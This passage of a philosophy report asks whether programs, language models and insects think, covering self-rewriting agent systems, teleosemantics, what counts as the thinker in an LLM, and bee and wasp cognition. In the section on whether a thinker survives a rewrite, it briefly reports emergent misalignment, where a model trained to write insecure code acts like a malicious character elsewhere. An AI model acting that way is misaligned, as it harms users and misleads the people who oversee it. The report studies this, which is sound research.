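Young children are a problem for a demanding version of Perlis's view. In one experiment, three-year-olds saw a closed sweet box and said that it contained sweets. The experimenter opened it to reveal pencils, then asked what they had thought was inside before. They answered "pencils", a mistake that four-year-olds did not make. Perlis does not want to conclude that three-year-olds lack consciousness. He suggests that they may have forgotten, and that it is enough for a creature to distinguish the present from what it was doing a moment ago. Three-year-olds can surely do that, but this weaker requirement is hard to tell apart from ordinary short-term memory.

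### What self-inspection can add

Self-inspection is not enough for thinking either. The program that prints 50 contains a description of itself, and a program written in 3-Lisp can examine and change its own running state, but neither needs to have any thoughts. Perlis himself notes that engineers had built many introspective machines, none of them conscious. Meeting Lindsey's criterion of metacognitive representation would be more significant, because at least one of the system's states would then represent another. But a system that could only report that its processing was unusual would not be reasoning about anything.

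Self-inspection can improve the thinking of a system that already represents the world. If the thermostat program could represent the reading from a jammed sensor as its own estimate, and detect that the estimate had stopped responding to the heater, it would have reason to distrust the sensor rather than change its code. A language model that could tell a remembered fact from a guess could hedge only when it was guessing.

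If a system could introspect reliably, outsiders could also learn about its states by asking. At present a denial is poor evidence, because a state can influence a model's behaviour without the model reporting it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a state associated with pain into a language model. The state changed the model's behaviour, researchers could detect it in the part of the network that forms the answer, and they could train the model to name it without error. Without that training, the model reported the state almost no more often when asked than it did in matched control conditions, with a single exception of 2.2 percentage points.

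## Programs that rewrite themselves, and what the thinker would be

A program that can read its own code can usually change it too. Whether this is a stronger sign of a mind depends largely on what the program changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates updates to a language model's weights from updates to its scaffold. Another useful distinction is between changes that only store a value and changes to the procedure a system uses to change itself.

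| What changes | Self-editing thermostat program | Language model in a scaffold | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stored value | A new reading goes into the log | New text goes into the conversation | Remembers where the keys are |
| A learned weight | The threshold, in effect | Parameters change during training | Improves a tennis serve through practice |
| Working instructions | Never | The agent writes itself a new tool | Starts to use a checklist |
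| The procedure for making changes | Never | The agent rewrites the code that plans its edits | Learns to study by self-testing instead of rereading |

The thermostat program edits its source file, but it changes only the threshold and never an instruction. If its programmer had kept the threshold in a separate settings file, the program would heat the room in the same way without editing its code. Each night it measures an error and adjusts the threshold by a fixed rule that can only raise it. The program learns much as a network does when training adjusts its weights, but it has only one weight.

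Many early learning programs also had fixed learning rules. Ren and colleagues give the example of Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which played better with experience but could not change how it learned. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, could rewrite its own problem-solving rules, but its user had to interpret the results and remove the unproductive rules by hand. A system can also change how it learns without editing code. In 1993 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a neural network that could learn to modify its own weights, including the weights that controlled those changes.

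### From proofs to tests

Schmidhuber's best-known proposal, the Gödel machine of 2003, may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. According to *Gödel Machines*, the machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code and a utility function, which is a formula for how well it is doing. It then searches systematically through possible proofs and carries out a rewrite when it finds a proof that the rewrite would increase its expected utility. The proof must also show that rewriting now is better than searching for another change, so Schmidhuber calls every rewrite globally optimal. A short history of AI, *2006* (2007), adds that even a rewrite that destroys the proof searcher is globally optimal.

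After a cold day, a Gödel version of the thermostat program could add 0.4 to its threshold only if it first proved, from axioms about the heater, the house and the weather, that a higher threshold would bring the average closer to 19.0 °C. A valid proof could still reach a false conclusion if an axiom were false. For example, if one axiom stated that the sensor is accurate and the sensor jammed, the program could prove that it should heat a room that is already warm.

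Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that such proofs are impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions. For example, a tool for running tests may improve a coding agent's performance in one setup and worsen it in another. Their system replaces the proof with an experiment. The system starts with one coding agent, made of a language model and a simple scaffold, and repeats the following steps.

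1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. A high test score makes an agent more likely to become a parent and a large number of offspring makes it less likely, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming problems, starting with ten and adding more if it does well.
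5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

An agent can join the archive even if it scores worse than its parent, because a poor version may lead to a good one several generations later. Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents gave themselves better editing tools, ways of managing long texts and a form of peer review. Scores improved less when the original agent made all the edits or when the system kept only the latest version.

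The language model stayed frozen throughout, and no agent could edit the code that picked parents and maintained the archive. The system therefore changed its working instructions a great deal, but it changed only part of its procedure for making changes.

### Changing the way changes are made

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies another fixed part of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the step that turned test logs into an instruction for the next edit, which its designers had written by hand. The system got better at improving itself only because editing its own code is a programming task, like the tests. Getting better at writing poems would not make an agent better at rewriting itself.

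A hyperagent is a single program that contains an agent that does a task and an agent that makes edits, and it can change both. The researchers tested hyperagents on two tasks, predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and designing rewards to train a simulated robot. On new test cases, the median score rose from 0 to 0.71 for papers and from 0.06 to 0.37 for the robot. The initial score for papers was 0 only because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format. When the researchers kept the editing agent fixed, the scores reached only 0 and 0.21. A Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand to each task scored 0.59 and 0.35, which was not significantly different from the hyperagents' scores.

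The researchers also tested whether the editing procedure itself had improved. They took editing agents that had evolved on papers and robots and had them build a program to grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Over 50 rounds, the original editing agent typically made no improvement, while the evolved ones made large gains. Nearly all of the benefit came from the editing agents, not from the task agents that the researchers had carried over with them. The editing agents had learned general methods, such as keeping notes between rounds and tracking which versions did well.

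*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changed the evidence used for each edit. An agent in this system can compare its own attempts at different tasks, or compare its failure with another lineage's attempt at the same task. Suppose two failures each have five possible causes, and only one cause is on both lists. If the failures have the same cause, comparing them identifies it, while either failure alone would leave five possibilities. A fairly small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, improved from 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot when only its scaffold evolved.

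In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), one agent likewise edits both itself and a second agent, which designs optimisation algorithms. People still supply the standard of success in these systems. The system in *Hyperagents* also had a frozen language model and, in the main experiments, a fixed rule for choosing parents. *Hyperagents* states that it has not shown unlimited or self-accelerating improvement.

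### Whether rewriting matters to thinking

Any program that rewrites itself has an equivalent that stores the changeable instructions as data and uses a fixed part to carry them out. Python works this way, since its interpreter stays the same when the thermostat program edits its file. If only self-modifying programs could think, whether something thinks would depend on where we draw the line between program and data. The requirement would also be too strict, because a person could think for an hour without learning anything new.

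How a change came about may matter more. Dretske, whose rat learned to follow white walls, built a theory of representation on this idea. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, he began with indication. A state indicates a condition if, in the right circumstances, the state never occurs without it. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, but it would stop doing so if squirrels began to ring doorbells. Indication can't be mistaken, because a state that occurs without the condition doesn't indicate it. To allow for mistakes, Dretske held that a representation must have the function of indicating something. A state gets this function when a process such as learning recruits it to control behaviour because of what it indicates.

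In 1986 Dretske argued that representing something definite requires learning. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down to mud without oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet can lead them up to their deaths. This counts as a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field. Dretske thought that an animal's ability to learn new ways of detecting the same distant thing could settle such questions about function.

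One objection is that an animal stops learning when it dies, so it has only a finite list of ways to detect the distant thing. The state could then represent the items on that list rather than the distant thing. Requiring learning also seems to exclude innate senses. By 1988 Dretske no longer required learning for a state to have content, but he still required it for the content to explain what the animal does.

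The thermostat program fails this later condition because an engineer gave the temperature reading its job, and the nightly edit doesn't change that job. A trained network comes closer to meeting it, because training can strengthen an inner state's effect on the output when the information that state carries reduces errors.

### Whether test-and-keep selection can supply a purpose

Teleosemantics is a family of theories that explain what a state represents by its function, and usually explain that function by a history of selection, which may include learning as well as evolution. For example, a signal in a frog's brain makes its tongue shoot out in a certain direction. On one version of the theory, the signal represents an insect in that direction because an insect must be there for the tongue to do what evolution selected it to do.

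According to the philosopher Larry Wright, the function of X is Z if Z is a result of X's being there, and X is there because it does Z. Suppose a hyperagent keeps a record of earlier versions' scores, and its descendants survive because this record helps the editing agent choose better edits. The record is then there because it helps choose edits, so that is its function. The record does this reliably only if the scores are right, which gives it accuracy conditions of a sort.

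Wright's original formula counts too many effects as functions. If a man grips a live electric pole and the current stops him from letting go, the formula implies that his grip has the function of letting the current through. Similarly, an edit could persist without being useful if it happened to prevent later versions from deleting it. Wright later required that the result be beneficial in some way. Eighty rounds are also few enough for a useless feature to survive by accompanying a useful one, so researchers would need to remove a feature and test the agent again before crediting it with a function.

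The thermostat program has no such history. It calculates a new threshold but never tries alternatives or checks whether the last edit helped, so any function the threshold has comes from the programmer.

A critic can say that the same is true of evolved agents. People chose the tests, wrote the code that picks parents and started the process to get better programs. But setting the standard of success doesn't determine what every part of the result is about. Shepherds bred sheepdogs for their own purposes, yet what a dog sees when it sees a sheep doesn't depend on the shepherd's intentions. The comparison is limited, because dogs' ancestors already had eyes and needs of their own, so breeding worked on states that already represented things.

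The language model's role raises another problem. Natural mutations are blind, but the model writes each edit in response to a log of failures, as an engineer might. If the model intends the edit to help, the new feature gets its purpose partly from that intention. Teleosemantics can't use the intention to explain where meaning comes from, because an intention already has meaning. According to the encyclopedia, a naturalistic theory requires the selection to be non-intentional.

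The theory would then have to explain the model's own states by its training, which Goldstein and Levinstein count as a suitable process of selection. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers disagree about which processes qualify. Some accept conditioning, and one has proposed that selection occurs when a brain keeps some connections and loses others, even though connections don't reproduce. On that proposal, ordinary training would probably qualify.

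Test-and-keep selection can plausibly explain what the record of scores is for, but not what the language model's states are about, because the model was frozen before the first round. If anything in these systems thinks, the model probably does most of the thinking, and rewriting the scaffold mainly gives it better tools and notes.

### Swampman

Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance creating a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a living person. Swampman walks and talks like the original, but neither evolution nor learning has shaped him, so on a teleosemantic theory his states represent nothing. This seems far too strict. He may be unable to think about the original's wife, whom he has never met, but surely he can notice that the water he is standing in is wet and the bank is dry.

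David Papineau, a leading defender of teleosemantics, replies that the theory is about what representation really is, not our everyday concept of it. Like Phillips on consciousness, he uses the example of water and H2O. A liquid on another planet that looked and tasted like water but wasn't H2O would not be water. Similarly, Swampman could fit our everyday concept of a thinker but lack the history that, according to Papineau, all real representation shares.

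Schulte, whose theory of perception also uses functions, objects that the two cases differ. Being H2O explains why a glass of water behaves as it does now, but a history of selection doesn't explain how a brain works now, since Swampman's brain works the same way without one.

Papineau answers that the nature of a kind has to explain why certain features occur together across its members, which is different from explaining how each member works. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies all have sharp senses, large mouths and the ability to swoop. They share this combination because each evolved to catch insects in flight, not because they inherited it from a common ancestor. Similarly, very different animals have inner states that guide behaviour, improve through learning and let the animal recognise the same thing under varying conditions. Papineau argues that selection explains this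 combination and is therefore what makes something a representational system.

This is a good answer as long as Swampman is imaginary. Papineau accepts that if there were lots of real swamp creatures, selection would not be a feature that all representers share. With software, it is harder to rule out real cases. Engineers often write records of test scores by hand, and a handwritten record could be identical to an evolved one, with the same code around it. If handwritten programs came to have the whole combination of features, selection would no longer explain the combination. So far, the programs that come closest to having it are mostly trained networks, which fits Papineau's account if training counts as selection.

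The doubt about Butlin's chance replica of a person also applies to the two identical programs. They could differ in where their purposes came from, and perhaps in which particular things their states refer to, but they could hardly differ in whether they think.

### Which thing would be thinking

So far, this report has used "the program" and "the system" loosely for whatever might think. Olson (2019) argues in *The Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence* that this hides a serious problem. If thinking takes place, something must be doing it, and with a computer it is surprisingly hard to say what that would be.

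The obvious candidate for the thinker is the computer itself, and Olson considers this the best answer, but it has odd consequences. If a desktop computer that had never thought before ran a thinking program for an hour, it would think for that hour and then stop. Switching it off and erasing its data would not destroy the thinker, because the computer would still exist. And nobody could move the thinker to another computer by transferring its data, because that wouldn't move the hardware.

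Another candidate is the program, meaning a sequence of instructions that many computers can run. Olson says this is impossible to take seriously. The sequence exists before any computer runs it. If one copy were happy and another unhappy, the same thinker would be both at once. An abstract sequence also can't change, so on this view no program could rewrite itself. When the thermostat program replaces 19.0 with 19.4, the file then holds a different sequence, and the old sequence is unchanged.

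The thinker might instead be the collection of electronic events that occur while the program runs. Such a collection can begin, change and end. But Olson objects that if thoughts are events, this view makes thoughts do the thinking, which is like saying that dances dance.

Some philosophers compare the thinker to a clay statue. Kneading a lump of clay into shape creates the statue and squashing it destroys the statue, but the lump survives both. Similarly, starting the program would create a thinker made of the same matter as the computer. Olson replies that the computer and the thinker would then be physically identical, yet only one of them would think. Other philosophers divide objects into parts that last for limited times. The thinker could then be the part of the computer that exists only while the program runs, but the computer would also be thinking during that time, so there would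 be two thinkers.

If the thinker is hardware, it presumably doesn't include the keyboard. Olson considers a rule that the thinker consists only of the parts directly involved in thinking, which would make it a thin, spidery object weighing an ounce or two. But seeing a face and remembering a name may involve different circuits. Applying the same rule to each activity would then mean that one thing saw the face and another remembered the name.

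One could reply that no single object is the right answer, and that we choose whichever is useful to talk about. Olson thinks this fits only a view like Dennett's, on which computers differ from thermostats only in degree. But it may fit other views too. It can be unclear which air molecules belong to a storm, but whether there is a storm doesn't depend on what is useful to say. Similarly, the difficulty of drawing a thinker's boundaries shows at most that they are vague.

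### Models, instances and conversations

Large language models make it even harder to say what the thinker would be, because one model can hold thousands of conversations at once. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out the main candidates that Chalmers distinguishes.

- **The model** is the abstract function that its architecture and parameters define. Like Olson's sequence of instructions, it can't change during a conversation, and it behaves very differently in different contexts.
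- **A physical instance** is a piece of hardware that is running the model. A data centre in New York may process one message and a data centre in Texas the next, while a single chip works on several conversations at once.
- **A virtual instance** is the model as it runs in one conversation, whatever hardware it uses. If the service switches to a different model halfway through, a new virtual instance takes over.
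- **A thread** is a series of virtual instances, each of which takes over the conversation from the one before.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers favours threads as the thing we talk to. He describes them as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which leaves open whether they really have minds. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* recounts his comparison of a thread to an online shopping cart. Computers in several places may maintain the cart, but it is still a real thing that keeps its contents and responds to clicks.

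The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that no single being is present throughout a conversation with a chatbot. He compares the chatbot to a clinic where patients see a different doctor at each appointment. Giving each doctor a full transcript of the earlier appointments would not make them all the same doctor. Keeling and Street (2026) call this position illusionism because it treats the character in a conversation as a projection of the user's mind.

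*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* replies that the doctors have different brains and memories, whereas each step of a conversation uses the same parameters and text. In a closer comparison, one doctor's brain would be restored to the same state before each appointment, and the transcript would be added to the doctor's memory. Derek Parfit held that what matters in survival is a chain of overlapping memories, intentions and character traits, whatever causes it. By that standard, this doctor might well survive from one appointment to the next.

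Beckmann and Butlin argue that the transcript is not the only link between steps, because later steps also use intermediate results that the model stored from earlier tokens. In Llama 3 70B, predicting the token after the 101st uses 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 such links, each of which can carry 128 numbers. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the virtual instance is a better candidate than the thread, because a conversation's connections are much richer within one model than across a change of model.

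The number of links is less decisive than it seems. If a service deletes the stored results between messages, the same model can use the transcript and its parameters to rebuild everything the links carried. Birch can say that his doctors also form rich thoughts when they read the notes. Beckmann and Butlin still have a good reply, because the same model rebuilds nearly the same states, whereas two doctors who read the same notes may think quite different things.

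### Whether the thinker survives a rewrite

The candidates disagree about what happens when a program replaces its own code or a conversation moves.

| If the thinker is | After the thermostat program's nightly edit | When an evolving agent writes a new version | When a conversation moves to another data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hardware | Same | Same, if both run on one machine | Different |
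| The program or model, as a type | Different program | Different scaffold, same language model | Same |
| One run or virtual instance | Different, since it restarts | Different | Same |
| Whatever has enough psychological continuity | No psychology to continue | Depends on what carries over | Probably the same |

For the thermostat program, the table tracks only objects, since we have no good reason to think there is a thinker that could be lost. Ordinary ways of counting programs still conflict. On Linux, the restart command `os.execv` replaces the running program without creating a new process, so the operating system lists it under the same process number before and after. But the restart deletes the day's log, and only the new threshold, which is saved in the file, survives.

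When an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine writes a modified version of itself, the parent stays in the archive and may later write another. A parent with two offspring can't be identical to both, because the offspring would then be identical to each other, and they aren't. "Self-improvement" is therefore a misleading name for this process, which is more like having children than learning, although the children keep almost all of the parent's code. On Parfit's view, a parent's relation to each child could contain most of what matters in survival, even though the parent is identical to neither.

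How much of a thinker survives an edit also depends little on the edit's size. Beckmann and Butlin describe research on emergent misalignment, in which developers train a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, and it begins to act like a malicious character in unrelated conversations. They suggest that the thinker might be a persona, a stable pattern of character and values that either the model as a whole or one of its instances sustains. On that view, a brief round of training that barely changed the parameters could replace the thinker, while a complete rewrite of the scaffold could leave it intact, as long as the persona stayed the same.

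## What insects and spiders can do, and which standards they meet

Insects can't hold a conversation or describe their thoughts, so we have to judge whether they think or perceive from what they do and how their brains do it. Some are known for repeating a fixed routine when it no longer makes sense, as a badly written program would.

### Wasps that repeat themselves

Carruthers offers an Australian digger wasp as a possible case of perception without thought. The female builds a mud tower with a bell-shaped end above her nest, and the tower keeps out a smaller parasitic wasp. He thinks perception guides each stage of the building and a simple rule ends each stage. He says the wasp can't make even a minor repair, or adjust when an experimenter buries the tower in sand.

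His description closely matches the wasp in *An Investigation of the Mechanisms Underlying Nest Construction in the Mud Wasp* (Smith, 1978), but that wasp was less rigid than the one he describes. It first builds a straight stem about 3 cm high, then curves it until the opening is about 20° from horizontal, and finally adds the bell. When Smith twice piled 15 mm of soil around unfinished stems, four wasps built them higher, and the funnels ended up within 4 mm of their original height above the ground. When he raised the soil after the curve had begun, the wasps kept building as before, and the bell hit the ground before they could finish it.

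Repairs were also mixed. Eight wasps patched holes they could reach. Four others had a hole in the neck of an almost complete funnel, too far from the rim for them to keep their grip while working. They examined the hole, waited between ten minutes and twenty hours, and built a second funnel on top of it. Another wasp with an unusually narrow funnel could brace her legs against its sides, and she plugged the same kind of hole from inside.

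According to Smith, each stage of building produces the stimulus that starts the next. A hole in the neck looks like the hole in the ground where building normally begins, so a wasp that starts adding mud to it from outside goes on to build a whole new funnel. This chain of conditions would be almost as easy to program as a thermostat, although the repairs need a separate routine. Carruthers understates what the wasp can do, but he is probably right that she has no idea of the finished funnel or its purpose. The experiments don't show that she perceives in Burge's sense, since she might merely register the stem's length by measuring it against her own body.

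A better-known story is about wasps of the genus *Sphex*. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to the entrance of her burrow, goes inside to inspect it, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the usual version, she did this forty times and never pulled the cricket straight in. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called such mindless routines "sphexish", and Dennett repeated the story for thirty years.

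Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its source and found that the evidence had been mixed from the start. The naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported the forty repetitions in 1879, also wrote that wasps of the same species in another colony were no longer fooled after a few attempts. George and Elizabeth Peckham tested an American wasp on three days. On two of those days she pulled her prey straight in after four repetitions, and on the other she did so after seven. In a much larger 1985 study, Jane Brockmann moved the prey up to fifteen times for each of 31 wasps. Twelve repeated the inspection every time, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for the prey, and four failed to finish for other reasons.

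The repetition can also be useful, because some wasps use the trip inside to turn round, and prey can get stuck if a wasp pulls it in badly. Even so, breaking out of a loop is weak evidence of thought. The self-editing thermostat program would keep raising its threshold if its sensor jammed, but a programmer could end the loop by adding one line that counts the attempts.

Keijzer also describes a more impressive ability in another digger wasp, which looks after several nests at once. She inspects each nest without bringing any food, and the number of caterpillars she finds affects how many she brings later that day and the next. Researchers confirmed this by changing the contents of artificial nests. She therefore acts on stored information about nests she can't currently see, rather than responding only to what is in front of her.

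### How bees find their way

A honeybee that has found good food returns to the hive and dances on the vertical comb. She runs straight ahead, circles back and runs again. The angle between her run and the vertical matches the angle between the sun and the food, so a run 30° to the right of vertical means the food is 30° to the right of the sun. The duration of the run indicates the distance, at roughly one second per kilometre according to American Scientist's *Expanding Consciousness* (2019).

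Many insects also keep track of their own position by path integration, which means adding up the directions and distances they have travelled. If an insect goes 300 m east and then 400 m north, the straight route home is

√(300² + 400²) = 500 m,

in a direction about 37° west of south. This calculation doesn't require any knowledge of the landscape, but small errors accumulate.

Carruthers describes experiments in which Randolf Menzel and colleagues caught bees that were about to leave for a feeder, released them at random places some distance from the hive, and tracked each one with a small radar transponder. The bees first flew in the direction they would have taken from the hive, which was now wrong. They then circled, apparently lost, before flying straight to the hive, or straight to the feeder and then to the hive. Carruthers argues that flying directly to the feeder from an arbitrary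 place requires a map-like memory and the ability to work out a new route from it.

Wang, Mach and colleagues (2025), in *Waggle-dance-recruited honeybees expect landscape structures*, tested whether bees connect a dance with their own memories of the area. They trained a few bees to fly to a feeder along a gravel road running north from the hive. Other bees, which had never visited the feeder, followed the trained bees' dances. The team released some of these followers at the hive, some beside a similar road, and some on open grassland only 185 m from that road. All 21 bees released at the hive first made a directed flight based on the dance, as did 19 of the 24 released by the other road and 12 of the 21 released on the grassland.

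The two remote groups did not differ significantly in that respect, but they searched differently afterwards. Bees released by the road searched along it and along another road parallel to it, while bees released on the grassland mostly stayed near the release point. Bees from a hive 4.4 km away, released at the same roadside, did not follow the road, so a general attraction to roads doesn't explain the difference. The dance gives only a direction and a distance, so the bees must have remembered the road.

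### Explanations without a map

The psychologist Edward Tolman made taking new shortcuts the classic sign of a mental, or cognitive, map, but simpler processes can also produce this behaviour. In the 1980s, the biologist James Gould reported that honeybees flew directly between two feeding places by a route they had never taken. According to *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, other researchers could reproduce this result only when prominent landmarks at one place were visible from the other, so the bees could simply fly towards them.

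A shortcut can also come from adding two remembered routes. Suppose that a tree stands 300 m east and 400 m north of the hive, and a feeder is 300 m west and 400 m north of it. A bee at the tree may remember the way home from there, which is (−300, −400) in metres east and north. If she also remembers the way from the hive to the feeder, (−300, 400), the sum is

(−300, −400) + (−300, 400) = (−600, 0),

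so she should fly 600 m west. She can find this route without a single map that contains the hive, the tree and the feeder.

Some insects appear to do something like this. In *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*, ants took new shortcuts between known feeding places while walking in channels that hid every familiar landmark. Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, found that walking bumblebees could store several routes in long-term memory and recall them at a familiar place. Cruse and Wehner (2011), in *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, built an artificial network that combines path integration with separate memories for landmarks.

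Flying bees are harder to study. *Path integration and optic flow in flying insects* accepts that bees take shortcuts between familiar places, but finds no conclusive evidence that insects use path integration during flight. *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour* reports results that support the idea. When a tunnel forced bees to leave the hive in the wrong direction, they turned towards the feeder's expected position as soon as they came out, though no landmark could have guided that turn.

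A small drone can find its way home using little memory. In *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights* (Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues, 2026), the drone first made a short flight around its base, modelled on those bees make before they start foraging. From this flight, a neural network learned to use a camera image to estimate the direction and distance to the base. The drone could then fly far away, return by path integration, and use the network to correct the accumulated error. With a 3.4-kilobyte network, it came within 0.5 m of the base on every flight of 30 to 110 m. With a 42-kilobyte network, it did so on 70% of flights of 200 to 600 m in windy conditions.

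The drone only had to return to its base, whereas some of Menzel's displaced bees flew straight to a feeder. But a drone that also stored the route from its base to a feeder could reach the feeder by the same addition that the bee at the tree used. The radar flights are therefore strong evidence that bees combine spatial memories, but weaker evidence that they combine them into a map.

Researchers still disagree about whether honeybees use a cognitive map. Thirteen researchers replied to one claimed demonstration with a letter titled *Still no convincing evidence for cognitive map use by honeybees* (Cheung, Collett and colleagues, 2014). Menzel (2023), in *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees*, still argues that bees have a memory with a metric layout. Wang and colleagues, who include Menzel, think a map best explains their results, but a bee that had separately stored "road on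 the northward route" might behave in the same way. *Emergent spatial goals in an integrative model of the insect central complex* notes that nobody has found insect cells comparable to those that support maps in mammals, but that an insect map might use entirely different cells.

Bees could keep information apart from motivation, as Carruthers requires of beliefs and desires, even if they have no map. He argues that they must have a shared store of information, because giving each activity its own system would mean repeating the same calculations at least five times, which would take a lot of brain tissue. Cruse and Wehner's model, a leading rival to the map, avoids that duplication without using a map. It also has a separate motivation network that affects which memories become active.

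One of his most striking examples is less well supported. James and Carol Gould trained some bees to a feeder on a boat in the middle of a lake and others to one on the shore, at the same distance from the hive. When the Goulds made both sugar solutions much stronger, both groups danced, but only the dances for the shore attracted recruits. As the boat moved closer to the far shore, more bees flew to it. Carruthers suggests that the bees checked each dance against a mental map and rejected food in the middle of a lake. He adds that another group later happened to get the same result. However, Wray and colleagues reported the opposite in 2008, in *Honeybees do not reject dances for 'implausible' locations*. The radar experiments are much better evidence that bees combine a dance with what they already know.

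### Colour and shape

In *Perception*, Burge claims that "representational mind" begins in the arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders, because they are the simplest animals known to have perceptual constancies. He gives the example of colour constancy in the bumblebee's retina, citing *Bumblebees directly perceive variations in the spectral quality of illumination* (Dyer, 2006). In Dyer's experiment, bees walking along a tunnel to reach sugar solution took significantly longer when the light changed from simulated daylight to light without ultraviolet, or to light like that of a blue sky, although the task did not require them to distinguish colours.

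This shows that bees notice a change in the light itself. The experiment did not directly measure colour constancy, which is the separate ability to see a flower as the same colour when the light changes. The two abilities are compatible, since a bee that can tell what the light is like may be able to correct for it. Dyer concludes that bees can use several mechanisms to find coloured targets under different lighting.

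A constancy in the retina may also be no more than registration, like the ratios that Foster and Nascimento studied. That makes Burge's simplest example of perception one of his weakest. Suppose a flower reflects 60% of blue light and the leaves behind it reflect 20%. When the blue light is 100 units, the eye receives 60 units from the flower and 20 from the leaves. If the light falls to 50 units, the eye receives 30 and 10. The ratio is 3 to 1 both times, so an eye that responds to the ratio responds the same way in both lights, with hardly any processing.

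Recognising shapes across senses is better evidence. In a 2018 experiment that American Scientist describes, bumblebees learned to distinguish artificial flowers that looked identical but had small scented holes arranged in a circle or a cross, which the bees explored with their antennae. When the researchers then removed the difference in scent and made the patterns visible, the bees recognised the shapes by sight. Solvi and colleagues reported a similar result for solid objects in 2020. Bees that had learned to tell cubes from spheres by touch in the dark could do it by sight in the light, and vice versa.

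The stimulation in these experiments changes far more than when a flower moves into the shade, because a sphere stimulates the antennae and the retina in almost entirely different ways. Some inner state must stand for an arrangement or a shape in a form that both senses can use. This state plausibly has accuracy conditions, since the bee would be wrong if it treated a cube as a sphere, but it needn't be a picture.

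### Rules and numbers

*Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains* (Giurfa, 2025) reviews what honeybees can learn with about a million neurons. In one experiment, bees flew past a sample, such as a coloured disc, on their way into a Y-shaped maze. Inside, they found sugar only if they chose the disc of the same colour. Bees trained on colours then matched vertical and horizontal stripes that they had never seen. They could also transfer the rule between smell and sight. Other bees learned the opposite rule, to choose whatever differed from the sample.

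An association between blue and sugar can't explain this, because the bees applied the rule to new things. But they may not need a concept of sameness. They remember the sample for only about five seconds, so they might just learn to approach whatever seems familiar, or to avoid it when the rule is reversed.

Another experiment comes closer to testing recombination. Bees learned to choose displays in which two images differed and were in a certain spatial relation, such as one above the other. They applied both requirements to new images. When choosing between a display that met only the spatial requirement and one that met only the difference requirement, the bees had no preference, which suggests that they gave each equal weight.

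Bees can also match groups of two or three items when the colours, shapes and arrangement change, but they begin to fail at four. Some researchers doubt that bees respond to number at all, because displays with more items also differ in visual pattern. Monash University's *Bees pass the maths test* reports a 2026 study in which analysing the displays as bees see them strengthened the evidence that they respond to number.

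Bees can learn that the sign "N" goes with two items and apply this to new displays. But they can use the link only in the direction they were trained, whether from sign to number or from number to sign. A person who knew that the sign stood for two could go in both directions. The bees seem to have learned a one-way link, much like an associative transition.

*Insects and the Problem of Simple Minds* (2008) doubts that bees apply concepts to what they sense. It points out that people with blindsight can probably learn from training even where they say they see nothing, so learning a task is not enough to show that an animal has concepts. This objection is strongest for tasks that reward one particular stimulus, and weaker when bees apply two requirements together to images they have never seen.

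### Bees that decline a hard choice

In 2013, Clint Perry and Andrew Barron gave free-flying honeybees a visual task that varied in difficulty. The bees got a reward for a correct choice and a punishment for a wrong one, but they could also leave without choosing. They left more often when the task was hard, which raised their proportion of correct choices. They also used this option in a new task. This could mean they monitor their own uncertainty.

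Perry and Barron also considered an associative explanation. In an invented example, a reward is worth 1 to the bee, a punishment −1, and leaving 0.2, because leaving lets her try again soon. On an easy trial she is right 90% of the time, so choosing is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average. On a hard trial she is right half the time, so choosing is worth 0. If she has learned these values, she will choose on easy trials and leave on hard ones, without representing anything about her own state of mind.

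The transfer to a new task counts against the simplest version of this explanation, in which the bee has learned a separate value for each display. But she could have learned that the exit is generally worth using when no option strongly attracts her. To meet Lindsey's criterion of metacognitive representation, she would have to register that her attraction is weak, as well as being weakly attracted. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, so whether bees monitor themselves remains disputed.

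### Spiders that choose a route

Jumping spiders hunt by sight and often have to detour to reach their prey. Carruthers describes an experiment by Tarsitano and Jackson in which a spider on top of a pole could see prey on one of two raised platforms. To reach it, the spider had to climb down and find the right one of two artificial trees, without seeing the prey again until the end. The spiders succeeded, even when they had to start by walking away from the prey or pass the wrong tree on the way.

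Tarsitano and Andrew then filmed where spiders looked before they set off. The prey hung straight ahead, with one possible route on the left and another on the right. The spiders chose each route equally often when both were complete, but strongly preferred the complete one when the other had a gap. They traced each route backwards from the prey with their eyes, looked back at the prey when they came to a gap, and soon looked mostly at the complete route.

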